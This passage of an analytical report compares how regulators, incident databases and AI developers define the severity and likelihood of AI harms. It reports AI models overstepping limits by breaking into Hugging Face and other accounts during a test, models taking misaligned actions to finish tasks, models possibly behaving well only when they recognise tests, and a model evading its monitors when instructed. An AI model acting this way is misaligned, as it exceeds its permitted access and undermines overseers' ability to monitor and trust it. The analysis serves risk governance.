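- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Harm to one person is enough, so the law requires a certain severity of harm, whatever its breadth. The word "irreversible" excludes a lot. For example, if an AI system shut down a city's waterworks for a month and engineers then restored service, the disruption might not qualify, although any resulting illness could. Mengesha and colleagues object that the definition leaves out many harms that are serious by common sense. They also point out that the reports go to different authorities, and that nobody has a duty to combine or publish them.

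California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. The act lists four kinds:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
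- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The clauses on stolen weights and loss of control require only one injury, but it must result from the exact cause named. The clause on deception requires no harm, because it makes a rise in the likelihood of harm reportable. It is the closest thing on the list to a category for near misses.

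### The Hugging Face incident on each scale

Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a July 2026 test, they also broke into four accounts on four publicly available services. Another company, Modal Labs, said that OpenAI's agent had accessed its systems, but Hugging Face later clarified that Modal's own infrastructure was intact. Even the number of organisations affected therefore depends on whether access to a customer's account counts as harm to the service provider.

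Nobody was reported hurt. The likely grades below are inferences from each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Likely grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, early CSET scale | Anything up to "Critical" | Near-disruption at a global scale counts |
| Ladder of Perset and Aranda | Incident, and perhaps serious hazard | Some harm to property, and a plausible path to much more |
| OECD monitor | Low | No injury or death |
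| MIT tracker | Negligible for physical harm, higher for financial loss | The financial grade depends on the cost of the response |
| AIAAIC taxonomy of Pownall and colleagues | A type of harm | The taxonomy sorts by type |
| EU "serious incident" | Unclear | Depends on how serious the damage was and whose data the models reached |
| California's "critical safety incident" | Probably not one | No injury, and far less than $1 billion in damage |

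The incident ranks low on scales that measure only the harm people suffered, but it can rank high on scales that also count harm that could have happened. Many developers download models from Hugging Face, so an attacker with the same access might have harmed a large number of them. The OECD's form allows both ratings, because a person can select more than one level of severity for the same event.

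If the models reached personal data, the breach might count as an infringement of fundamental rights in the EU even if nobody suffered from it, because the clause on such infringements does not contain the word "serious". In California, the clause on deception could apply if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. That clause excepts only tests designed to bring out deception, so the exception would not necessarily apply just because the models were taking a test.

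OpenAI used yet another standard. According to Fortune, it said it had found no other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face breach, which it called "a platform-level compromise". "Severity" here seems to mean how deeply the models got into the system. This differs from both intensity and magnitude, but it was probably the most useful measure for a company deciding whether its containment had failed. OpenAI's later pause in training is also easier to explain by the depth of access than by the small amount of damage.

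### Why a count of incidents is not a likelihood

The likelihood of a harm is the number of times it occurred divided by the number of occasions on which it could have occurred. Incident databases don't count those occasions. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often that use does harm, and how much of the harm people report. If the number of records doubles, a change in any of the three could be the reason.

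Self-driving cars are an unusual case in which both the number of crashes and the distance driven are available, because American regulators require companies to report certain crashes and the industry estimates the miles driven. The rate of crashes with injury or property damage fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to about 5.4 in 2025, as the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million. The number of these crashes rose from 537 to 1,021, so the count alone would have suggested that the cars were becoming more dangerous.

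Counts of harms are also unreliable for most uses of AI. Mengesha and colleagues searched two databases for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching records in 2024 and twelve in 2025. The estimated number of harms in those records rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, mainly because two of the new records described large groups of users or chatbots. In the OECD's monitor, matching American records rose from 8 to 77, but removing duplicates and general articles left one case for 2024 and three for 2025.

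They then made their own estimate from company figures and surveys. Harmful conversations in the United States rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while conversations in which users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%. This estimate has its own weakness, since it applies OpenAI's data to every company's chatbots.

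Duplicates are common in the OECD's monitor because it follows each event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. Coverage of the Hugging Face breach continued as new victims came to light, so the breach could easily have produced several records. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which combines records from the OECD, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, keeps records separate when it is unclear whether they describe the same incident, because a missed merge leaves a duplicate, "whereas a wrong merge erases an incident".

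Reliance on the press creates a further bias. Before a harm enters a database, someone has to notice it, attribute it to AI, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report and judge it to be within its scope. If only half of the harms passed each of these six stages, 1 in 64 would appear. In practice the share varies greatly. A fatal crash involving a self-driving car in America will almost certainly appear, while a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises poor districts in a country where few people speak English probably will not. MIT says its tracker also misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

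Near misses could teach us the most about rare disasters, but they are the hardest events to count. Perset and Aranda class them as hazards, and Mengesha and colleagues found 5,312 hazards and 9,218 incidents in the OECD's monitor. But the hazard category also includes general warnings about what AI might do, so the total is not a count of near misses. Newspapers also seldom report failed attacks. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident to include events that could have caused harm, and a reporting system that used this definition could collect near misses directly from companies.

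Even so, the databases give a lower limit on total harm, provided someone has removed the worst duplicates. Their descriptions show how a harm came about, which can help developers prevent the next one, as accident reports do in aviation. They can also show a trend if the biases stay roughly constant from year to year. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses the data more modestly, to track how the share of coverage shifts between 14 themes, which measures attention rather than harm.

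In Mengesha and colleagues' method, an analyst estimates harm and use in two periods, and a simulation then gives the probability of each trend. For self-driving cars, there was a 91% probability that use was rising while harm per mile fell. For chatbots and self-harm, the corresponding probability was 59%. The method could not classify deepfake scams or AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, because attackers do not disclose how often they try. Incident records therefore give developers little help in estimating how likely a deliberate attack is, even though such attacks are among the main dangers that frontier safety frameworks cover.

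## Where does likelihood enter a company's decision?

Developers have to judge how likely deliberate attacks are because they decide whether to release a model before anyone has had the chance to misuse it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic follow roughly the same three steps. They test whether the model has a dangerous ability, choose safeguards, and decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Likelihood matters little when they test the model but a great deal when they decide whether to accept the remaining risk. None of the three policies sets a numerical limit on likelihood.

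Imagine a model that can guide a biology graduate through growing and releasing a known pathogen. Each company would ask different questions about it.

| Step | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Does it give novices meaningful help in creating known threats? | Does its help to attackers with modest resources result in "additional expected harm at severe scale"? | Can it significantly help people with basic training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage? |
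| Safeguards | How likely is severe harm with the safeguards in place? | How likely are misuse and the failure of safeguards, and what would follow? | Will users or thieves become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm? |
| Acceptance | Do the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk? | Is the increase in the likelihood of harm acceptable? | Do the benefits justify the remaining risk? |
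| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The "appropriate governance function" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

### OpenAI: ability first, likelihood later

OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best tools available, because a determined attacker might get the same performance out of it. It starts with automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Experts can follow up with slower studies, such as laboratory trials. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model counts as High.

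The pathogen model would meet the threshold if it gave people with a basic technical background "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools of 2021. The committee does not have to consider how many such people want to start an epidemic. OpenAI set the threshold because it expects attacks to become more likely once models reach this level, but it does not check that expectation for each model.

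Because the tests can be wrong, the committee also has to consider a different probability, the chance that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. The committee therefore weighs all the evidence and can depart from the scores. If it thought there was a 30% chance that the pathogen model had crossed the threshold, it could ask for more research. OpenAI does not specify how high that chance must be before the model needs safeguards, though it starts work on them once a model "appears likely" to cross the threshold.

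Likelihood becomes explicit at the next step, when OpenAI evaluates "the likelihood that severe harms could actually occur". Staff list the plausible ways someone could use the model to cause the harm. The biology graduate might disguise the requests, open new accounts after a ban, or use a stolen copy of the model. For each route, staff choose safeguards, decide how to measure their effectiveness, and set the level of effectiveness required. The evidence might include how much effort professional testers need to defeat the safeguards, how quickly OpenAI fixes a known weakness, and how many accounts a tester can open without detection.

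OpenAI used to rerun the capability tests with the model's safeguards switched on, but it now calls that approach flawed. A model that refuses every question in a standard test may still answer when someone asks in an unusual way, so a low score would be weak evidence that misuse is unlikely.

The committee then receives a report that assesses the residual risk. OpenAI prescribes no unit or format for this assessment, so "a 1 in 10,000 chance per year" and "low" would both be valid. The committee can recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for stronger safeguards, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and formally accepts any residual risk. The same person appoints the committee's members and can decide without consulting them. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

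When OpenAI released Astra, its *Safety overview* (2026) compared the model's behaviour with its predecessor's but gave no probability of severe harm. OpenAI has since proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It would like these documents to become full safety cases, but acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Such a rule would have developers consider the likelihood of harm earlier, during training rather than at release.

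### Google: expected harm in the threshold

Google includes likelihood in the threshold itself. Its weapons threshold requires "additional expected harm". If that phrase is taken literally, Google would have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how much the model would improve their chances of success, and how many people each attack would harm.

The tests Google describes are narrower. It defines a critical level as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm, then measures how close a model is to having them. A slightly lower "alert threshold" gives early warning. In practice, Google seems to test ability much as OpenAI does and to assume that the expected harm follows from it.

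The phrase "expected harm at severe scale" is also ambiguous, because Google does not explain whether the outcome or the expected toll has to be severe. If the pathogen model added a 1% chance of an attack with 5,000 deaths, the attack would be severe but the expected toll would be only 50 deaths. If the expected toll has to be severe, a small chance of a large disaster might never reach the threshold.

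A model below every threshold passes automatically, because Google reasons that such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. The pathogen model would not pass automatically, so Google would have to assess the residual risk, considering how well the safeguards resist attack, how many people would have access, and what similar models other companies already offer. A private trial with a few trusted testers could be acceptable even if a public release was not.

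Google can also accept weaker safeguards if data on past incidents suggest that few people try to misuse models with this ability. This is sensible for common crimes such as fraud, but much riskier for a new ability, because the lack of past attempts may only mean that nobody could have succeeded.

Google considers the safeguards adequate if they have reduced "the increase in likelihood of harm" from the release to an acceptable level. Of the three companies' tests for acceptance, this one refers to probability most directly. But Google does not say what increase is acceptable or which body decides. For misuse, it requires the decision only before an external release. Its own staff could keep using and training the pathogen model, because Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by insiders.

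Google handles uncertainty differently when the danger is a model that acts against human control. A model reaches the threshold for this risk if it is stealthy and understands its own situation well enough that Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. A lack of evidence therefore favours caution. If nobody could tell whether the probability was 0.1% or 10%, the model would be over the threshold, whereas under a rule based on expected harm someone would first have to argue that the harm was likely enough to matter.

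### Anthropic: a question answered by argument

Anthropic's weapons thresholds, like OpenAI's, describe abilities. Anthropic's policy addresses likelihood in its column of recommendations for the whole industry, under which a developer should make a "strong argument" that using the model or stealing its weights will not make individuals and small teams "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm.

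Anthropic expects to meet this standard for known weapons but offers no guarantee, because attackers adapt. For novel weapons, it promises certain protections but does not say whether it expects them to meet the standard.

"Significantly more likely" could refer to a ratio or a difference. Suppose the pathogen model raised the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 10 in 100,000 to 50 in 100,000. The attack would be five times as likely, but the increase would be only 0.04 percentage points. Two developers could therefore disagree about whether the model passes the test, and both could defend their reading.

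Anthropic sets a lower threshold for sabotage that could lead to a later catastrophe, since it need only be "plausible" that a model could carry it out. At that stage, Anthropic allows a fairly simple safety argument based mainly on what the model cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument needs evidence about monitoring and how the model tends to behave.

Anthropic makes these arguments in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones, so the company judges their combined risk at a given date, whereas OpenAI and Google judge each release. If a model is much more capable, Anthropic analyzes it separately between reports. For each threat, Anthropic assesses the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, then explains whether the benefits justify the total risk. It could therefore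 accept a model with a higher remaining risk if it thought the model's benefits were large enough.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report and any plans that depend on it. They then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company.

### What "very low" and "low" rest on

Anthropic (2026) introduced its Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk", but it gives the overall ratings in words. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR agreed, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models.

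By August the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The rating rose partly because Anthropic had seen models take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, the investor news service Webull reported.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with eight claims, most of them about probability or expected harm. One is that severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour, and that nobody has discovered, is "very unlikely". Four arguments support it:

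- experience with earlier models makes such misalignment "unlikely";
- experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment make it "somewhat unlikely";
- the way Anthropic trained these particular models makes it "somewhat unlikely";
- tests of the models' behaviour make it "unlikely".

The conclusion is stronger than any of the four arguments, which is reasonable only if they are largely independent. Suppose someone starts with even odds that the misalignment exists. Each "unlikely" argument divides the odds by four, and each "somewhat unlikely" argument divides them by two. If the arguments are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 64 (4 × 2 × 2 × 4), a probability of about 1.5%. If all four share a flaw, the true probability could be closer to the 20% that the best single argument gives. Anthropic lists one possible shared flaw among the report's limitations: models may recognise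 tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model that behaved well only when it noticed a test could mislead people about its own alignment and that of its predecessors.

Combining likelihoods expressed in words also leaves a wide range of possible values. Anthropic argues that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if this misalignment did exist. A reader who takes "very unlikely" as 1% and "somewhat likely" as 70% gets a 0.3% chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail (0.01 × 0.30). A reader who takes them as 5% and 55% gets 2.25% (0.05 × 0.45). The second figure is more than seven times the first, and few people would call a 2% chance of global catastrophe low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR.

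The ratings for weapons depend heavily on whether the safeguards were running. In August, Anthropic disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months while the filters against biological weapons were off. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic then raised its past rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

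The number of messages shows how large the gap was but is weak evidence of how probable an attack was. That probability depends on whether any of the contractors wanted a weapon, and Anthropic presumably knew more about them than about members of the public. Still, anyone who relied on the earlier rating was relying on filters that did not cover all the traffic.

Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. Its best task-based tests had become too easy to measure how much the models were improving. METR (2026) had already concluded in May that the February report did not adequately support its rating for this threat. Anthropic had also said in February that ruling out that its models had crossed the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

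The reports do give outsiders something to criticise. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi wrote that he had been sceptical of the reports at first, but that Anthropic was revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information it did not have to disclose.

### More likely than what?

The companies mostly use a fixed or AI-free baseline for their thresholds, then consider rival models when they decide whether to accept the risk. The figures below are invented and assume a 50 in 100,000 chance per year of a catastrophic attack if the pathogen model is available without safeguards.

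| Without the new model, attackers have | Where companies use this baseline | Yearly chance of attack | Increase from the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools of 2021 | OpenAI's High biological threshold | 10 in 100,000 | 40 in 100,000 |
| Today's tools, but no generative AI | Google's misuse thresholds | 12 in 100,000 | 38 in 100,000 |
| The best AI models of 2023 | Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons | 15 in 100,000 | 35 in 100,000 |
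| Rival models available now | All three companies, when accepting risk | 40 in 100,000 | 10 in 100,000 |

A company that tolerated an increase of 20 in 100,000 would reject the model on any of the first three baselines and release it on the fourth, even though the attackers and the help they get would be the same in every case.

The first three baselines are similar in this example but could diverge. If cheap laboratory equipment made attacks easier for everyone, Google's baseline would rise but OpenAI's would not, so OpenAI might attribute to the model some of the danger that came from the equipment. Anthropic's baseline includes whatever help the chatbots of 2023 could give, so that help does not count towards its threshold.

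Using rival models as the baseline makes the measured increase in risk much smaller, and the companies differ in how strictly they limit this practice. OpenAI's committee routinely considers the risk from other companies' models. But OpenAI can lower its own requirements only after rigorously confirming that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also find that lowering them would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

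Anthropic requires its board and the trust to approve a Risk Report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Anthropic must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. In the example, Anthropic would have to discuss the full risk of 50 in 100,000 as well as the extra 10.

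Google has no comparable conditions, but it considers rival models as one of several factors in its ordinary assessment. If another company's model has the same ability and weaker safeguards, Google considers its own release less likely to add materially to the risk. It can also recommend weaker protection for a model's weights for similar reasons.

There is good reason to consider rivals' models, because if attackers can already download an equally capable model with no safeguards, strict controls on a second one may prevent very few attacks and will inconvenience many honest scientists. But a rival can withdraw its model or improve its safeguards. If that lowered the fourth baseline from 40 to 15 in 100,000, the increase from the pathogen model would grow from 10 to 35 without any change to the model. A company that relies on this comparison therefore has to repeat it after release.

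### Why a rate of bad answers is not a probability of harm

Companies can measure some things about safeguards precisely, such as the share of harmful requests that a model answers. Google gives refusal rates as an example of evidence that attackers are unlikely to get around its safeguards. A developer could easily turn such a rate into a numerical limit by promising, for instance, to release a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 harmful requests in a test.

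That rule would be clear, and outsiders with the test could check it. But the 5% is a share of requests, not the probability of an attack, which depends on how many people seriously try, how many attempts each makes, and how much the answers help them.

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tries 50 wordings has a 92% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Suppose 40 people a year do this, and that for each one who gets an answer there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it leads to a successful attack. The expected number of successful attacks is then about 0.037 a year, or one every 27 years.

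Now suppose the developer bans each person after three attempts and can stop them from opening new accounts. Each person's chance of getting an answer falls to 14% (1 − 0.95³), and the expected number of attacks falls to one every 175 years, even though the model's rate of bad answers is still 5%. This is why it is useful for OpenAI to consider how many accounts a tester can open, which a refusal test would not measure.

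Real attempts are not independent. A model may refuse every version of one request, or somebody may find a phrase that works nearly every time and post it online. The test result also depends on the mix of requests. A model could pass by refusing a thousand crude questions about poisons while answering the few technical ones that a trained chemist would ask.

The same caution applies to comparisons between models. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better on those tasks, but it does not mean that the chance of a disaster has halved, because a more capable model could do more damage when it misbehaves. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to, so a low number of flags is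 slightly less reassuring.

### Ability as a stand-in for likelihood

Companies have good reasons to start with a model's abilities. They can test those, but they cannot count the people who secretly want to start an epidemic. There is also no record from which to calculate a rate for harms that have never happened, and OpenAI points out that such harms may still need significant safeguards.

Testing a model's abilities is also a good way to rule out danger. If a model gives attackers no useful help, it adds almost nothing to the chance of an attack, however many attackers there are, so the company doesn't need to estimate anyone's intentions. A company under commercial pressure would also find it harder to dispute a test result than to persuade itself that terrorists are rare.

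The weakness is that someone still has to judge likelihood when choosing the threshold. OpenAI sets its thresholds at abilities that cause a "meaningful" increase in the risk of severe harm, and its Safety Advisory Group approves the analysis behind them. Deciding what counts as meaningful requires a judgment about likelihood, but OpenAI does not publish how large an increase it had in mind. The yearly chance of severe harm could differ a hundredfold between the High thresholds for biology and cyberattacks, and nobody outside the company could tell.

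A threshold based on a model's ability also doesn't depend on how many people use it. Suppose 100 would-be attackers can use a public model just below the threshold, and it raises each one's chance of success from 1% to 2%, adding one successful attack on average. A more capable model raises the chance from 1% to 15%, but only five would-be attackers get past the checks on who may use it, so it adds 0.7 successful attacks on average. The first model would do more harm, yet under Google's rules it would pass automatically while the second would need a safety case. Google does consider the scope of a release, but only for models that have already reached a threshold.

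Tests of a model's abilities become less informative as models improve. When most frontier models were below the thresholds, a company could decide whether to release a model from these tests alone. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models' own limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release. Once a company's best models are all above a threshold, the test gives the same result for each of them. The company then has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough, which requires estimating the likelihood of harm without a numerical threshold to compare it with.

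## Which words are inconsistent or misread?

AI companies publish labels for what their models can do, but they rarely publish a figure for the risk that remains after safeguards. Outsiders therefore rely on the labels, and many of the words in them have several meanings.

| Word | One meaning | Another | A third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | OpenAI: the upper of its two capability thresholds | Google: every threshold in its upper tier | California: an incident that a developer must report |
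| High | OpenAI: the lower of its two capability thresholds | OpenAI: the standard of protection that a model at that threshold needs | EU AI Act: "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants |
| Severity | OpenAI: thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars | Software security: how badly a flaw exposes a system | OECD monitor: hazard, injury or death |
| Scale | EU AI Act: how far a harm spreads | OpenAI: the size of a harm, as opposed to its probability | OpenAI: "scalable" tests, which staff can run automatically on every model |
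| Significant | Google: harmful, but less than severe | British risk register: an impact of 4 out of 5 | OpenAI: the rise in risk that a High capability causes |
| Systemic | EU AI Act: tied to the most advanced models and able to spread | OpenAI's governance framework: that, plus California's catastrophic risks | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: involving society as a whole |

### "Critical"

Google's Critical levels cover much of what OpenAI calls High. If a model gave poorly resourced attackers serious help with a biological weapon, Google could rate it Critical and OpenAI only High. Someone who compared the labels might conclude that a Google model was more dangerous than an OpenAI model with identical abilities.

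Security engineers call a software flaw "critical" if it scores 9 or more on the usual scale of 0 to 10. The cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's framework also refers to flaws in "critical systems", presumably those that many people depend on. The word therefore has three different meanings when a model is rated Critical for finding critical flaws in critical systems.

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) used "critical" with two of these meanings. It described "critical" as the level at which models are unsafe to release, and also reported that an OpenAI tool had found "critical vulnerabilities" in software. The description of the level turned out to be wrong, because OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 while rating it Critical. The mistake was understandable in 2025, because OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of Critical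 models until it had specified safeguards for them, which it had not yet done.

Journalists also use "critical" in its everyday sense. The headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) stated that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation "as a critical risk". OpenAI had dropped the whole persuasion category. But "critical" was the highest of four levels for persuasion in OpenAI's 2023 framework, so a reader who knew that text might think OpenAI had once rated its models' persuasion risk as critical.

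### "High", and how an ability becomes a risk

The most common mistake is to report a capability level as a risk level. On 10 December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* said the company was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High' levels of cybersecurity capability". This was a precaution about what future models might be able to do.

The press changed the statement in several ways:

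- Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* correctly reported that models might reach High capability, then quoted a security executive who spoke of "high" risks.
- Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, a brief for Bloomberg, kept the words "as though" but replaced the capability with a "high" risk.
- Reuters' *OpenAI warns new models pose 'high' cybersecurity risk* (2025) reported that the models "could" pose such a risk, although its headline left out "could".
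- Axios wrote that they were "likely" to.
- ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator warns of cybersecurity vulnerabilities in newer AI models* reversed the meaning and warned that new versions of ChatGPT could themselves be at risk of a breach.

The mistake then reached an incident database. The OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025), an entry in its AI monitor, groups at least 30 articles about the announcement. One is a Spanish article about jobs that AI may eliminate. The monitor classed the event as a hazard, so a developer's statement about its own planning now counts towards its total of AI hazards.

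OpenAI defines a High capability as one that significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, so the label is related to risk. But it describes the model before safeguards, and even then the probability of harm may be low in everyday terms. In the invented pathogen example, the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack was 50 in 100,000 when the model was available without safeguards. Few people would call a 0.05% chance "high", although the harm could be enormous.

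Confusing a model's risk scores before and after safeguards can also make a change of policy look larger than it was. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it reduced the dangers, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". But the limit in OpenAI's 2023 framework applied to the score after safeguards, so the company could already release a model that scored high without safeguards if they brought its score down to medium. The change was to replace this fixed limit with a judgment about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

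OpenAI is partly responsible for the confusion between risk and capability. In 2023 it listed abilities in tables under the heading "Risk level", with four levels from low to critical. In 2025 it removed "low" and "medium", which it said had played no part in its decisions, and renamed the other two as capability thresholds. Yet when it announced that change, OpenAI referred to a rival releasing a "high-risk system", where the framework's wording is a system with "High or Critical capability". In 2026 OpenAI called levels that describe what a model can do "risk tiers".

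In its 2023 framework, OpenAI also promised a scorecard with separate ratings for risk before and after safeguards. The scorecard's successor, the Capabilities Report, covers only whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI has no standard levels for the risk that remains after safeguards, so the only one-word rating a journalist will find for a new model describes its abilities rather than how dangerous it is.

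SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) also described OpenAI's capability levels as risk levels. Its headline was accurate, but the article called the levels a "rating system for AI risks" and explained when a model "poses a Critical cybersecurity risk".

OpenAI's descriptions of High also vary. The framework's cybersecurity threshold refers to attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". The December 2025 announcement described High models as able to attack "well-defended systems" through flaws unknown to the software's makers, or to help with complex intrusions. OpenAI described Astra's Critical abilities in similar terms nine months later. Someone who read only the two announcements could think the levels differed mainly in the number of systems attacked and the need for human guidance.

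### Details that changed in the retelling

Press accounts also left out OpenAI's doubts about whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical. Park (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Astra at ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, wrote that internal tests had found that Astra "crossed into" that level. OpenAI reached that conclusion only on 1 September, after more tests. Until then, it was strengthening safeguards because it was unsure, but Park's account made the decision look like a response to a proven danger.

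Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reported the uncertainty correctly and stressed that the assessment was preliminary. But it listed "harmful persuasion" among the areas the framework covers, about 16 months after OpenAI had removed that area. The article dates the framework to December 2023, so the writer may have relied on that version.

Replacing "or" with "and" can also change a threshold. Under OpenAI's rule, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems *or* devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story, joined the two abilities with "as well as", which implies that a model must have both. A model with only the first ability would need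 the stronger safeguards under OpenAI's rule but not under the story's description.

### "Severity" and "scale"

OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels". An exploit is a method of attack that uses a software flaw, and "severity" here describes the flaw rather than the harm an attack causes. It depends mainly on how easily an attacker can use the flaw and how much control it gives over the system. A very severe flaw in a program that runs only a chess club's website would hurt hardly anyone, while a moderate one in hospital equipment could kill someone.

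OpenAI's September 2026 post on Astra uses "severe" and "severity" in different senses. OpenAI described a test on 20 "high-severity" flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of "severe harm". A flaw can be high-severity without being able to cause severe harm in that second sense.

OpenAI has used "scale" and "severity" interchangeably when describing biological threats. In 2023 it warned of a new threat "on the scale of" the most dangerous class of biological agents, which have high mortality and spread easily. The 2025 version of the sentence uses "of the severity of" instead. Mortality concerns intensity and transmission concerns breadth, so each word has to cover both.

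The 2026 governance framework has a similar switch in wording. OpenAI estimates the "severity and probability" of harm when it analyses a risk, but considers the "scale and probability" of harm when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If severity meant intensity and scale meant breadth, the company would be analysing one quantity and deciding on another. The two can differ, as in the hypothetical attack on a city's water supply, which was mild in intensity but fairly broad. OpenAI probably means magnitude in both places, but an auditor would have to guess which meaning was intended.

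"Scale" can also refer to likelihood. OpenAI's High cybersecurity threshold covers models that remove obstacles to "scaling" attacks. If a criminal group used a model to attack 100 companies a month instead of 10, attacks would become more frequent, even if each did the same damage.

The OECD's entry on OpenAI's December 2025 warning lists the severity as "AI hazard", which does not indicate how large the harm could be.

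### "Significant" and "systemic"

Google's framework uses "significant" for the lower of its two tiers of harm, while the British risk register uses it for an impact of 4, which is near the top of its scale and can mean 201 to 1,000 deaths. A British official reading Google's framework could easily expect the lower tier to cover much larger disasters than Google intended.

Scientists call a result "statistically significant" if chance alone would rarely produce one at least as large. Suppose six of 20 novices complete a laboratory task with an AI model, and two of 20 complete it without one. A safety team might reasonably call this tripling of the success rate a significant increase, but with such small groups it would not be statistically significant. A company that reported "no significant uplift" could therefore mean that the model gave little help or that the study was too small to tell.

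OpenAI has used "systemic" in two senses when writing about the same danger. When it dropped persuasion in 2025, it argued that many of the problems needed solutions at a "systemic or societal level", where the word describes who has to deal with them. A year later, OpenAI's governance framework listed harmful manipulation as a "systemic" risk, which is a legal category. That category also includes California's catastrophic risks, so a poisoning that killed 51 people in one building could be a systemic risk even if nothing spread beyond it.

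### "Unlikely", "low" and "material"

Even experts can interpret the same words for probability differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to write that estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording (Kent, 1964, *Words of Estimative Probability*).

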